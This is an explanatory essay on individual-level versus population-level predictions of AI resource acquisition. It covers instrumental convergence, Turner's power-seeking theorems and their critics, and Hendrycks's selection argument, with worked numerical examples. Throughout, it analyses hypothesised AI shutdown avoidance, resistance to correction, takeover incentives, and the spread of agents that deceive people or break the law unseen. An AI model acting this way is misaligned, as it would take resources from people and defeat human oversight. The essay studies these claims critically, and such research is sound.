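# Individual-level and population-level predictions of AI resource acquisition

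## What are the two kinds of prediction about AI resource acquisition?

AI systems acquire resources when they gather things that are useful for many purposes, such as computing power, money, energy, data and access to other people's machines. A small amount of this is ordinary, since an AI agent (a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or placing orders) may have to rent a server to finish a job. But since at least 2007, researchers have predicted that advanced systems will gather far more than their jobs require, at the expense of people who need the same resources.

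Some of these researchers start from a single agent with a goal and work out what would serve that goal. Others start from many systems and work out which kinds people will copy. Their conclusions are easy to confuse because they use nearly the same words for different claims. An *individual-level prediction* is a claim about what a given AI system will do or probably do. A *population-level prediction* is a claim about how common a strategy or trait will be among many AI systems.

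### Reasoning from goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including a drive to acquire resources. He defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them.

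In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) called the general idea *instrumental convergence*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He noted that an agent without efficient technology for gathering more resources may not find it worth the effort, and that an agent with similarly powerful rivals may find that they have already taken the available resources.

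Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that some means would help with many goals, and the second is that agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Omohundro gave his chess robot no such competing values. We can't tell from the usefulness of money whether real systems also lack them.

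Other researchers have formalized this reasoning in terms of policies and reward functions. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of the world, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as any policy could. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources.

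### Reasoning from copying

*Selection* is the change in a population that occurs when some variants leave more copies than others. It requires variation among the members, inheritance (copies resemble their originals) and unequal copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes Darwin's example of a wolf population. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs. After enough generations, long legs have spread through the population. This can happen without any individual wolf's legs growing longer, because the short-legged wolves stay short-legged but leave fewer descendants.

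Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the same logic to AI. Agents differ in their goals and planning ability, developers build new agents out of old ones, and some agents find more users and imitators than others. *Fitness* here means the number of copies a variant leaves in the next cycle, whatever its designers wanted. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful to the user can make a product more likely to spread. He expects the most influential agents to be selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense. Even if some developers succeed in building altruistic systems, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

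### Four readings of one sentence

Omohundro and Hendrycks could both accept the sentence "AI systems will acquire resources". Linguists call a general statement like this, without a word such as "all" or "most", a generic. It doesn't specify how many members of the group it applies to. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes, although only about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten are. Some generics describe only the group as a whole, such as "tigers are widespread", which can be true of the species but not of an individual tiger.

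So the sentence about AI systems can mean at least four things:

1. This system will acquire resources beyond what its task needs.
2. Most systems of some kind would.
3. At least one system will.
4. Systems that do so will become more common.

An invented population of 1,000 deployed agents can show what each claim means. The agents buy computing power to carry out tasks for customers. Of these, 100 are *acquisitive*, meaning they buy more computing power than the task needs. The other 900 are *frugal*, meaning they buy only what the task needs. From time to time, the operators choose which agents to copy and which to retire, and each copy inherits the original's policy. For now, we assume that no agent's policy changes while it runs.

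Whether the claim about this system is true depends on the policy of the one agent in question, agent 412, and the situations it meets. If agent 412 is frugal, the claim is false, whatever the other 999 agents do. Someone who doesn't know which sort agent 412 is may still make the weaker claim that it will *probably* be frugal, given the mix, and that claim is also about one system.

The claim about most systems can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which kind of system it covers. It is false of the 1,000 deployed agents, since 900 of them are frugal. It might still be true of a much larger collection, such as all the agents a designer could produce by assigning rewards to states at random, most of which will never exist. But choosing goals at random does not by itself show that most agents would acquire resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow found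 that rational agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires they have. An agent could have both biases and still buy no more computing power than its task needs.

The claim that at least one system will acquire resources is the weakest of the four, because a single acquisitive agent makes it true. It follows from each of the other claims, as long as those are about systems that people actually build and run. It is still the claim to worry about if one agent acting alone could do serious damage, and a sample of 50 well-behaved agents would do little to refute it.

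The claim that acquisitive systems will become more common compares the number of such systems at two dates. If 100 of the 1,000 agents are acquisitive at the earlier date, the claim is true only if more than 100 are acquisitive at the later one. It can be true whether acquisitive agents are rare or nearly universal.

Three invented histories show how the claims come apart. "Most" here means most of the agents running at the later date.

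| Acquisitive agents, earlier and later | Agent 412 | This system (412) will | Most will | At least one will | More common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 200 | frugal | false | false | true | true |
| 900, then 600 | frugal | false | true | true | false |
| 100, then 100 | acquisitive | true | false | true | false |

In the history that runs from 100 to 200, the operators have replaced some frugal agents with copies of acquisitive ones, perhaps because the acquisitive agents finished jobs sooner and nobody looked closely at the bills. No agent has changed its policy, so an engineer who watched only agent 412 would have missed the real trend.

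The fall from 900 to 600 might happen because customers did look at the bills. Acquisitive agents are still the majority after the fall, so a newspaper could truthfully report both that most agents overbuy and that overbuying is declining.

If the number stays at 100 and agent 412 is one of the acquisitive minority, its owner has a problem that the population statistics do not show.

### Which argument supports which claim

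People use arguments from goals to support a claim about a particular system, usually by first supporting a claim about most systems. Omohundro describes one robot but intends his argument to hold for nearly any goal. The theorems concern most reward functions in a specified set. Applying them to agent 412 requires the further assumption that its reward function is a fair draw from that set, or close to it. Turner and colleagues themselves caution that designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Thorstad objects more strongly that an agent maximises the values it has, not the rearranged versions of those values that the theorems count when they refer to "most" reward functions.

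Arguments from selection are meant to establish the claim about what becomes more common. They do not require any agent to have resources as a goal, or to reason about goals at all. Hendrycks compares AI systems with lions and liver flukes, which behave as though they were maximising their fitness without intending to. An agent could buy too much computing power because of a quirk of its training and still spread, provided the quirk went along with something customers liked. So a selection argument could hold even if the argument from instrumental convergence failed completely. The argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on selection either. The case for expecting the chess robot to rob banks would be just as strong or weak if there were only one chess robot and nobody ever copied it.

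Philosophers of biology have long disputed whether selection can explain the traits of one individual, or only the mix of traits in a population. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that it can do both, since past selection for a trait can be part of the reason why a later organism has it. His argument is about explaining a trait that someone has already observed, not predicting one from a population trend. Nobody on either side of the dispute thinks that a rising share of dark moths shows that the moth in a particular box is dark. Inferring agent 412's policy from the trend alone would be an example of the ecological fallacy.

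The two kinds of prediction call for different evidence. A developer who wants to know whether a particular model overbuys can give it tasks and a budget in a test environment and check what it buys. The result is evidence about that model and its copies, so if 100 acquisitive agents were all copies of one model, testing that model would reveal a good deal about all of them. The test cannot show how many customers will choose the model next year, or which rival's agents will replace it. Predicting those things requires tracking which systems companies deploy, which ones they drop, and which ones developers use as the starting point for the next version.

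A clean test result is therefore weak evidence against Hendrycks, because he already allows that some developers may build well-behaved systems, and his forecast is about what happens to those systems' market share afterwards. Similarly, if a regulator finds that the share of acquisitive agents has held steady for two years, that is no reason to give agent 412 an unlimited purchasing account.

Remedies can also target individual agents or the population. Omohundro recommended building systems with cooperative goals and creating legal and enforcement structures around them. New goals change what an agent does with the opportunities it has. Laws can also change the population by affecting which agents are worth running. If customers refused to renew any agent that ended its tasks with unused computing power, the acquisitive share of the 1,000 would fall, even though the policies of the agents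 still running would not have changed.

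## What does a power-seeking theorem predict about an optimal agent?

Anyone who knows an optimal agent's reward function and its surroundings can work out what it will do. Power-seeking theorems address the more usual case, in which nobody knows the reward function. A *power-seeking theorem* is a proof that, for most reward functions in a specified set, the agent's policy keeps more options open than some alternative would. Whether this predicts anything about a particular agent depends on what "most" means.

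### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a finite number of states and actions, and a rule giving the probability that each action moves the agent from one state to another. The agent always knows its current state and receives that state's reward at every step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward three steps away counts one-eighth as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.5, and about 97% as much if γ is 0.99.

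Each policy produces a pattern of visits to states, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. An agent's options at a state are the patterns it could produce from there, and the theorems compare sets of these patterns.

Most of this section uses an invented example. An agent can either accept shutdown, a state it can never leave, or enter a corridor and from there settle permanently in state A, B or C. The agent cares only about where it ends up, which corresponds to a γ very close to 1.

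Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and the average is over a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

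Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, so the shutdown state's power is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. From the corridor the agent can choose the best of three end states, so the corridor's power is the average of the largest of three such numbers, which is 3/4. If the corridor led to 99 end states, its power would be 0.99.

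*Power* here means how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals it might have. It doesn't involve power over anybody. The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, so a person filling in a lottery ticket would have the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues agree that this sounds wrong, and they suggest a variant that counts only the policies the agent knows about.

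### What "most reward functions" means

The power of a state depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all give 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state, no state has more power than shutdown. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on that choice, so they compared each reward function with its rearrangements, which shuffle the same rewards among the states.

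The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of reward functions we can make by reassigning its numbers among the states. Suppose the rewards at the fork are 10 for shutdown, 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. We can ignore the rewards of the other states because this agent optimizes only for where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers to four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, so the agent shuts down. In the other 18, A, B or C gets the 10, so the agent continues. Continuing is therefore optimal for 3/4 of the orbit.

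With 99 alternatives to shutdown there are 100 end states, and each gets the largest reward in 1% of the arrangements. Shutdown is therefore optimal in 1% of arrangements, and continuing is optimal in 99%. These fractions are also probabilities for someone who doesn't know the rewards and considers every arrangement equally likely. Statisticians would say this person treats the rewards as *exchangeable*.

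The 2021 theorems guarantee less than this direct count. They use "most" to mean that, within every orbit, at least as many reward functions make one option strictly better as make it strictly worse. This guarantees only that the option is no worse for at least half of each orbit. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one vote and the favoured option can't lose. They acknowledge that giving every member an equal vote is an assumption.

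In larger environments there are too many arrangements to list, so the proof pairs them. Shutdown has one possible future, which is to stay in shutdown for ever. If we swap the labels "shutdown" and "A", this becomes staying in A for ever, which is one of the futures open to an agent that continues. The futures after continuing therefore include a relabelled copy of the future after shutdown. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A gives a function that makes continuing strictly best. Two different functions never become the same one after the swap, so each function that favours shutdown is paired with a different function that favours continuing.

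This argument needs a close match between the two sets of futures. The match is hardest to find when the result has to hold at every discount rate, because then the timing of each visit matters. If γ were 0, only our agent's next state would count. The choice would be between shutdown and the corridor, and equal numbers of reward functions would favour each. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, only the long run matters, and the condition is much easier to meet. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend not to stay in any one state for ever, though they may pass through it or pause there. An agent can't leave shutdown, so for most reward functions it avoids shutdown altogether.

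Actions that lead to more power are usually optimal for more goals, but not always. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3. When the rewards are random, the action leading to more power is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other is optimal with probability 2/3.

### One reward function at a time

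Suppose we learn that the agent's rewards are 10 for shutdown, 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The agent will then shut down. It has no 3/4 tendency to continue, because 3/4 is the share of the 24 possible reward arrangements in which an optimal agent continues, and this agent has only one of them. If A had the reward of 10 instead, the agent would certainly continue.

Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to ranges of them. For each reward function, most of its *rearrangements* make it optimal to keep options open. The original function may be one of the exceptions, so the results don't predict what each agent will do.

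The theorem is about a collection of possible goals, not of deployed systems. Suppose a developer gives all 1,000 deployed agents the arrangement that ranks shutdown highest. None of them continues, even though three-quarters of the goals in the orbit still favour continuing.

An individual system's behaviour depends on how its goal arose. If the goal is drawn uniformly at random from the orbit, the agent has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown. If instead a developer tries to give shutdown the largest reward and succeeds nine times in ten, the chance is 10%. Adding 96 more end states would raise the share of arrangements that favour continuing from 75% to 99%, but the agent's chance of avoiding shutdown would stay at 10% if the developer still succeeded nine times in ten. Turner and colleagues worry that developers might succeed less often, because they think it may be hard to specify rewards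 that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. This worry is reasonable, but they did not prove it.

In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) makes claims about both possible objectives and an individual agent. Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also suggests in the abstract, based on the theorems, that "the agent would very probably resist correction", which follows only if the agent's goal resembles a random pick from the possible objectives.

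### From keeping options open to taking resources

The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. Neither resources nor other agents appear in the theorems.

Suppose an agent can buy extra computing power or keep its money. If the computing power lets it reach every end state it could have reached anyway, plus some new ones, then most goals favour buying. But buying uses up money that could have paid for something else. If the computing power opens three end states and the unspent money would have opened five different ones, then five-eighths of the arrangements favour keeping the money. Whether most goals favour acquiring a resource or saving the money therefore depends on what the resource costs and what else the agent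 could have done.

Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which they don't. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Everyone has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power does limit another's, but then the prediction also depends on the other agents.

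Thorstad also objects that shutdown avoidance could explain why a system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. Thorstad relays Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Settling this would require a model containing both people and resources, which the 2021 theorems do not provide.

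### Agents that do not optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. This matters because real systems rarely find the best possible policy. The paper considers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a list of rewards. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings can switch its preference from the first set to the second.

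The quantitative version applies when, for every setting under which the procedure favours shutdown, there are n rearrangements under which it favours continuing, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour continuing as settings that favour shutdown, so continuing is at least as likely as shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit. At the fork, n is 3, so the fraction is at least 3/4. With 99 alternatives, it is at least 99%. This result proved a 2021 conjecture by Turner and colleagues that larger sets of options would produce proportionally stronger tendencies.

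The table shows five procedures applied to the fork, using the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1. Each row divides the 24 arrangements by which choice the procedure is more likely to make.

| Procedure | Continuing more likely | Equally likely | Shutdown more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the end state with the largest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose the end state with the smallest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
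| Choose at random among end states with rewards of 5 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Choose any end state at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 | 24 |

An agent that tries to minimise reward avoids shutdown in exactly as many arrangements as one that tries to maximise it. This suggests that the tendency has little to do with intelligence. It arises because there are three ways to continue and only one way to shut down. The agent in the third row is a *satisficer*, which accepts anything good enough. It never favours shutdown, though in half the arrangements it is indifferent between shutting down and continuing. The agent that always shuts down is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

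The random chooser has a 3/4 chance of continuing whatever its rewards are, so for this agent 3/4 is a prediction about an individual. For the agent that maximises reward, 3/4 is the share of reward arrangements in which it would continue. Once we know the arrangement, we know whether that agent would continue, and the 3/4 no longer applies. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the number is the same.

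The count also depends on what the rewards are assigned to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can begin with any of five moves. Suppose the character dies unless the first move is to climb down the ladder. If the rewards are assigned to first moves, then in four-fifths of the arrangements some other move has the largest reward, and the character dies. If they are assigned to where the character ends up, most arrangements favour climbing down, since the character has to be alive to reach almost all of those places. We therefore need to know what kind of thing an agent's goals are about before we can tell which count applies to it.

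Retargeting also requires a capable enough learning algorithm. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so changing the rewards for things in other rooms cannot get it out. Go-Explore, a 2021 method that searches more thoroughly, probably can be retargeted to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings. Whether that happens depends on what goals training produces, which is a separate question. They also list cases where their results do not apply or should not worry anyone, including a system whose goals already match human interests.

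### From the count to one agent

Thorstad tests the inference about an individual agent in the environment Turner and colleagues use as their main example. From the starting point, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It values shutdown at 3, each of the left room's two inner states at 2, each of the right room's two inner states at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would send it to the right, and swapping the 3 with one of the 2s could send it to the left. Thorstad objects to counting these rearranged values because none of the swaps has happened to the agent.

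The best defence of the theorem Thorstad can find is that the agent was lucky. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements, so if we build many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers with the example of an old lady trying to cross a street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), there would be 24 ways to arrange the four values, and 18 of them would give a crime the highest value. This is the same 3/4 as at the fork, but it would be absurd to conclude that Thorstad has only a one-in-four chance of being someone who helps. His upbringing did not assign his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

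This reply works well against the inference from counting, but it leaves open how well developers can train an AI system. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent with imperfect but reasonable training would learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That prediction is about training and needs its own evidence, because the failure of the counting argument does not support it.

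His other test replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states at our fork, which makes 100 end states in all. The best end state is then in Dreamland in 97% of the arrangements. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to enter Dreamland, although nothing outside Dreamland has changed.

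Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the result, the danger has an easy fix. If they object that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

The objection seems correct, but it also weakens the original count. If all 97 Dreamland states share a single reward, there are again only four rewards to arrange, and 3/4 of the arrangements favour leaving Dreamland alone. But if the 99 alternatives to shutdown are also so alike that they share a single reward, there are only two rewards to arrange, and the 99% falls to 50%. The high percentages require alternatives that the agent's goal could reward differently, with rewards that vary independently enough for every arrangement to be realistically possible.

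Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, the premise that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are selected at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. The analysis does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which fits the count at the fork. But it does not show that Sia is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival or gain her resources. Acts that allow more choices later sometimes do these things, but not always. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay her.

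The bias towards more choices can conflict with another bias that Gallow found, towards leaving less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a choice between two certain end states, and another leads to a choice among three gambles, each spread evenly over hundreds of end states. Each end state's reward is again a random number between 0 and 1, so each gamble's expected reward is about 1/2 however the individual rewards turn out. The first action is better whenever at least one of its two end states is worth more than 1/2, which happens about 3/4 of the time, even though it offers fewer choices. This does not contradict the 2021 theorems, because the gambles do not contain a relabelled copy of the certain outcomes. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that which bias would win in a particular decision is a difficult question, and that he has no idea.

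### When the goal matters less

Tarsney partly defends the older argument. Like Gallow, he considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about. He describes its position by the *lotteries* it could bring about, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that its possible strategies would produce. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

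If "wider" means only that the new range contains a relabelled copy of the old one, the agent is at least as likely to choose the wider range, but it may be no more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. Going down lets the agent choose either 1/3 for outcome 1 and 1/2 for outcome 2, or 1/6 for outcome 1 and 2/3 for outcome 2. A third outcome always has probability 1/6. Going down offers more options, but the agent will do it only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and it is equally likely to have the opposite preference.

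A stronger result holds when the new range extends the old one in every direction. The new range then contains a lottery close to the agent's favorite in the old range, but with slightly more probability on an outcome the agent prefers. So the agent does better with the new range whatever its goal is, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. This result doesn't depend on counting goals or on a fair draw, so it still holds when we fix one goal, but it assumes that the agent gives up nothing by gaining power.

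Our fork fails that requirement because an agent that continues loses access to the shutdown state, so an agent that values shutdown most will not continue. Tarsney accepts that real choices almost always involve trade-offs of this kind. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a perfect outcome, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second position, where its chance of the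 perfect outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

Absolute power avoids this problem. Tarsney defines it as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So the less an agent's rivals and circumstances could restrict it after a successful bid for power, the less we need to know about its goal to predict that success would be attractive.

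We would still have to know what the agent stands to lose by trying. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and expects 0.6 if it makes no bid for power. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, it will try when its chance of success is above 60%. An agent that is already content, expecting 0.95, will try only if its chance is above 95%. Tarsney thinks the argument may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where trying is dangerous and even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

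An agent might also object to seizing power in itself, much as Thorstad objects to robbing banks. Tarsney concedes that if this aversion were strong enough, we couldn't predict with certainty that the agent would seek power. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the agent might still lean towards power on balance. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it. Once developers have tried to train an aversion into an agent, we know something about its preferences, and a prediction about that agent has to account for how well the training worked.

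## What does a selection argument predict about a population?

Whether AI agents of a given kind will be common next year depends on which agents people copy, so we couldn't predict it just by knowing exactly what one of them wants. Selection arguments start with this copying.

### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

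1. Members of the population differ in their form or behaviour.
2. Different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable, so parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

The third condition requires both faithful copying and an advantage that lasts. If operators make three copies of each acquisitive agent for every two of each frugal one this year, and do the reverse next year, the mix will be back where it started after two years, even though every copy behaves just like its original.

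Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet three similar conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects many different agents to exist because households, companies and armies want different things from them. Retention requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones, and even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness will differ partly because competitors copy what sells, as TikTok's rivals copied its short clips.

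These conditions are easy to meet. One of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Chrome spread because people liked it, and Microsoft eventually built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology. Meeting the three conditions did not make Chrome hostile to its users. Hendrycks therefore needs a second premise, that selection among AI agents will favour selfish ones.

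His argument for that premise starts with competition between companies. Agents are cheaper than employees, so companies give them more work, and after months without mistakes the companies stop checking it. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. Agents told not to get caught have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and rivals will adopt them. The power-seeking theorems are also about options, but they use them to predict what an agent would choose, while Hendrycks uses them to explain why companies would choose an agent. He expects agents that deceive people and gather power to spread in the same way. He presents this story as speculative and allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

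Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly. He writes that when an AI system automates a task and leaves someone jobless, it is often behaving selfishly without any intent. An honest, inexpensive bookkeeping program could be selfish in this sense. So even if selfish agents take over the market, they won't necessarily gather more resources than their tasks need. Whether gathering resources gets agents copied is a separate question.

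### How the shares change

In the calculations that follow, operators copy an agent's policy, whether it is stored in the model's trained parameters, its code or its written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the *replicator*, which makes copies of itself, from the *interactor*, which interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects how much copying happens. In our population the policy is the replicator and the running agent is the interactor, since customers judge the agent's work and operators then copy its policy.

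Suppose, as before, 100 of the 1,000 agents are acquisitive and 900 are frugal. In each cycle, an acquisitive agent leaves 1.5 copies on average and a frugal agent leaves 1. An agent that stays in service counts as one of its own copies. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* uses the same convention in its definition of fitness.

| Cycles completed | Acquisitive agents | Frugal agents | Acquisitive share |
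|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 150 | 900 | 14% |
| 2 | 225 | 900 | 20% |
| 3 | 338 | 900 | 27% |
| 4 | 506 | 900 | 36% |
| 5 | 759 | 900 | 46% |
| 6 | 1,139 | 900 | 56% |

Acquisitive agents grow from a tenth of the population to a majority in six cycles, though no agent changes its policy. The 900 frugal agents could be the same 900 throughout, still working and buying only what they need.

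The general rule is short. If p is the acquisitive share, and acquisitive and frugal agents leave a and f copies each, then:

Next share = pa / [pa + (1 − p)f]

The shares depend only on the ratio of a to f, so they would be the same if acquisitive agents left 3 copies and frugal agents left 2. They would also be the same, apart from random variation, if the operators had room for only 1,000 agents and retired the surplus at random.

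Subtracting p from the next share gives the change over one cycle:

Change in share = p(1 − p)(a − f) / average number of copies

The term p(1 − p) measures how mixed the population is. It is zero when all the agents are of one kind, because selection then has no variation to act on, and it is small when one kind is rare. With the same copying rates, a single acquisitive agent among 1,000 would need 18 cycles to produce a majority. A smaller advantage also slows their spread. If acquisitive agents left 1.05 copies instead of 1.5, they would need 46 cycles to go from 10% to a majority.

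*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that when individuals inherit fixed behaviour, selection can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour after the environment changes, if that behaviour is rare enough at the start. When individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the delay no longer depends on that initial rarity.

How long these cycles take depends on how often people replace their agents. Six cycles take six years if a company picks a new model once a year, and less than a week if software revises an agent's instructions every night. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But very short cycles bring rapid change only if some agents are still copied at higher rates than others in each cycle.

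### When the agents change too

So far each agent's policy has stayed fixed. In practice, developers retrain their systems while customers are choosing among them, so a population can change in two ways at once. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates these two kinds of change.

Agents may also be less consistent than we have assumed. An agent *overreaches* when it buys more computing power than a task needs. If acquisitive agents overreach with probability 0.8 on each task and frugal agents with probability 0.1, the average probability over the 1,000 agents is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.

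Write z for an agent's probability of overreaching, w for the number of copies it leaves, and Δz for the difference between its copies' average probability and its own. A bar over a letter means the average over the current population, and E means the same thing for a longer expression. An agent that leaves more copies has more influence on the next population's average, so we weight each agent's contribution by w:

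Next average = E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄

Dividing by w̄, the average number of copies, corrects for any change in the size of the population. Now subtract the current average, z̄:

Change in average = (E[wz] − w̄z̄) / w̄ + E[wΔz] / w̄

The quantity E[wz] − w̄z̄ is the *covariance* of w and z. It is positive when agents that overreach more also tend to leave more copies, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. So we can write:

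Change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[wΔz] / w̄

*Price's equation made clear* calls the two parts selection and transmission. In our population, transmission is the change within lineages, where a lineage is a series of AI systems that share an inherited policy.

Suppose training cuts every agent's probability of overreaching by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72 for acquisitive agents and from 0.1 to 0.09 for frugal ones. The copying rates are still 1.5 and 1, so the average number of copies is 1.05.

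- **Selection.** E[wz] is 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.21. Subtracting 1.05 × 0.17 leaves a covariance of 0.0315, and dividing by 1.05 gives +0.03.
- **Change within lineages.** E[wΔz] is 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.08) + 0.9 × 1 × (−0.01) = −0.021, and dividing by 1.05 gives −0.02.

The average therefore rises by 0.01, to 0.18. As a check, after one cycle there are 150 acquisitive agents at 0.72 and 900 frugal agents at 0.09, so the average is (108 + 81) / 1,050 = 0.18.

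The population has got worse even though every lineage has improved. A developer who compared each agent with its predecessor would find less overreaching in every case, but a customer who hired an agent at random would be slightly more likely than before to get an inflated bill. Training would have had to cut the probabilities by 15%, not 10%, to hold the average at 0.17.

If the same training and copying continue, the average climbs to about 0.27 after seven cycles and then starts to fall, which could not be predicted by extending the trend of the first few cycles. By then only about a third of the agents are frugal, so selection can't raise the average as much, while training still reduces every agent's probability by a tenth in each cycle.

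The split between the two parts depends partly on convention. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the copies' trait values in the covariance instead of the parents', which makes the selection part +0.027 and the other part −0.017. The total is still +0.01, so people who disagree about how much of a change selection caused may only be using different versions of the equation.

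The equation also covers the simpler case in the table. If z is 1 for every acquisitive agent and 0 for every frugal one, the average of z is the acquisitive share. Since no policy changes, the second part is zero, and selection accounts for the whole rise from 10% to 14%. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture. It can therefore also describe changes during training.

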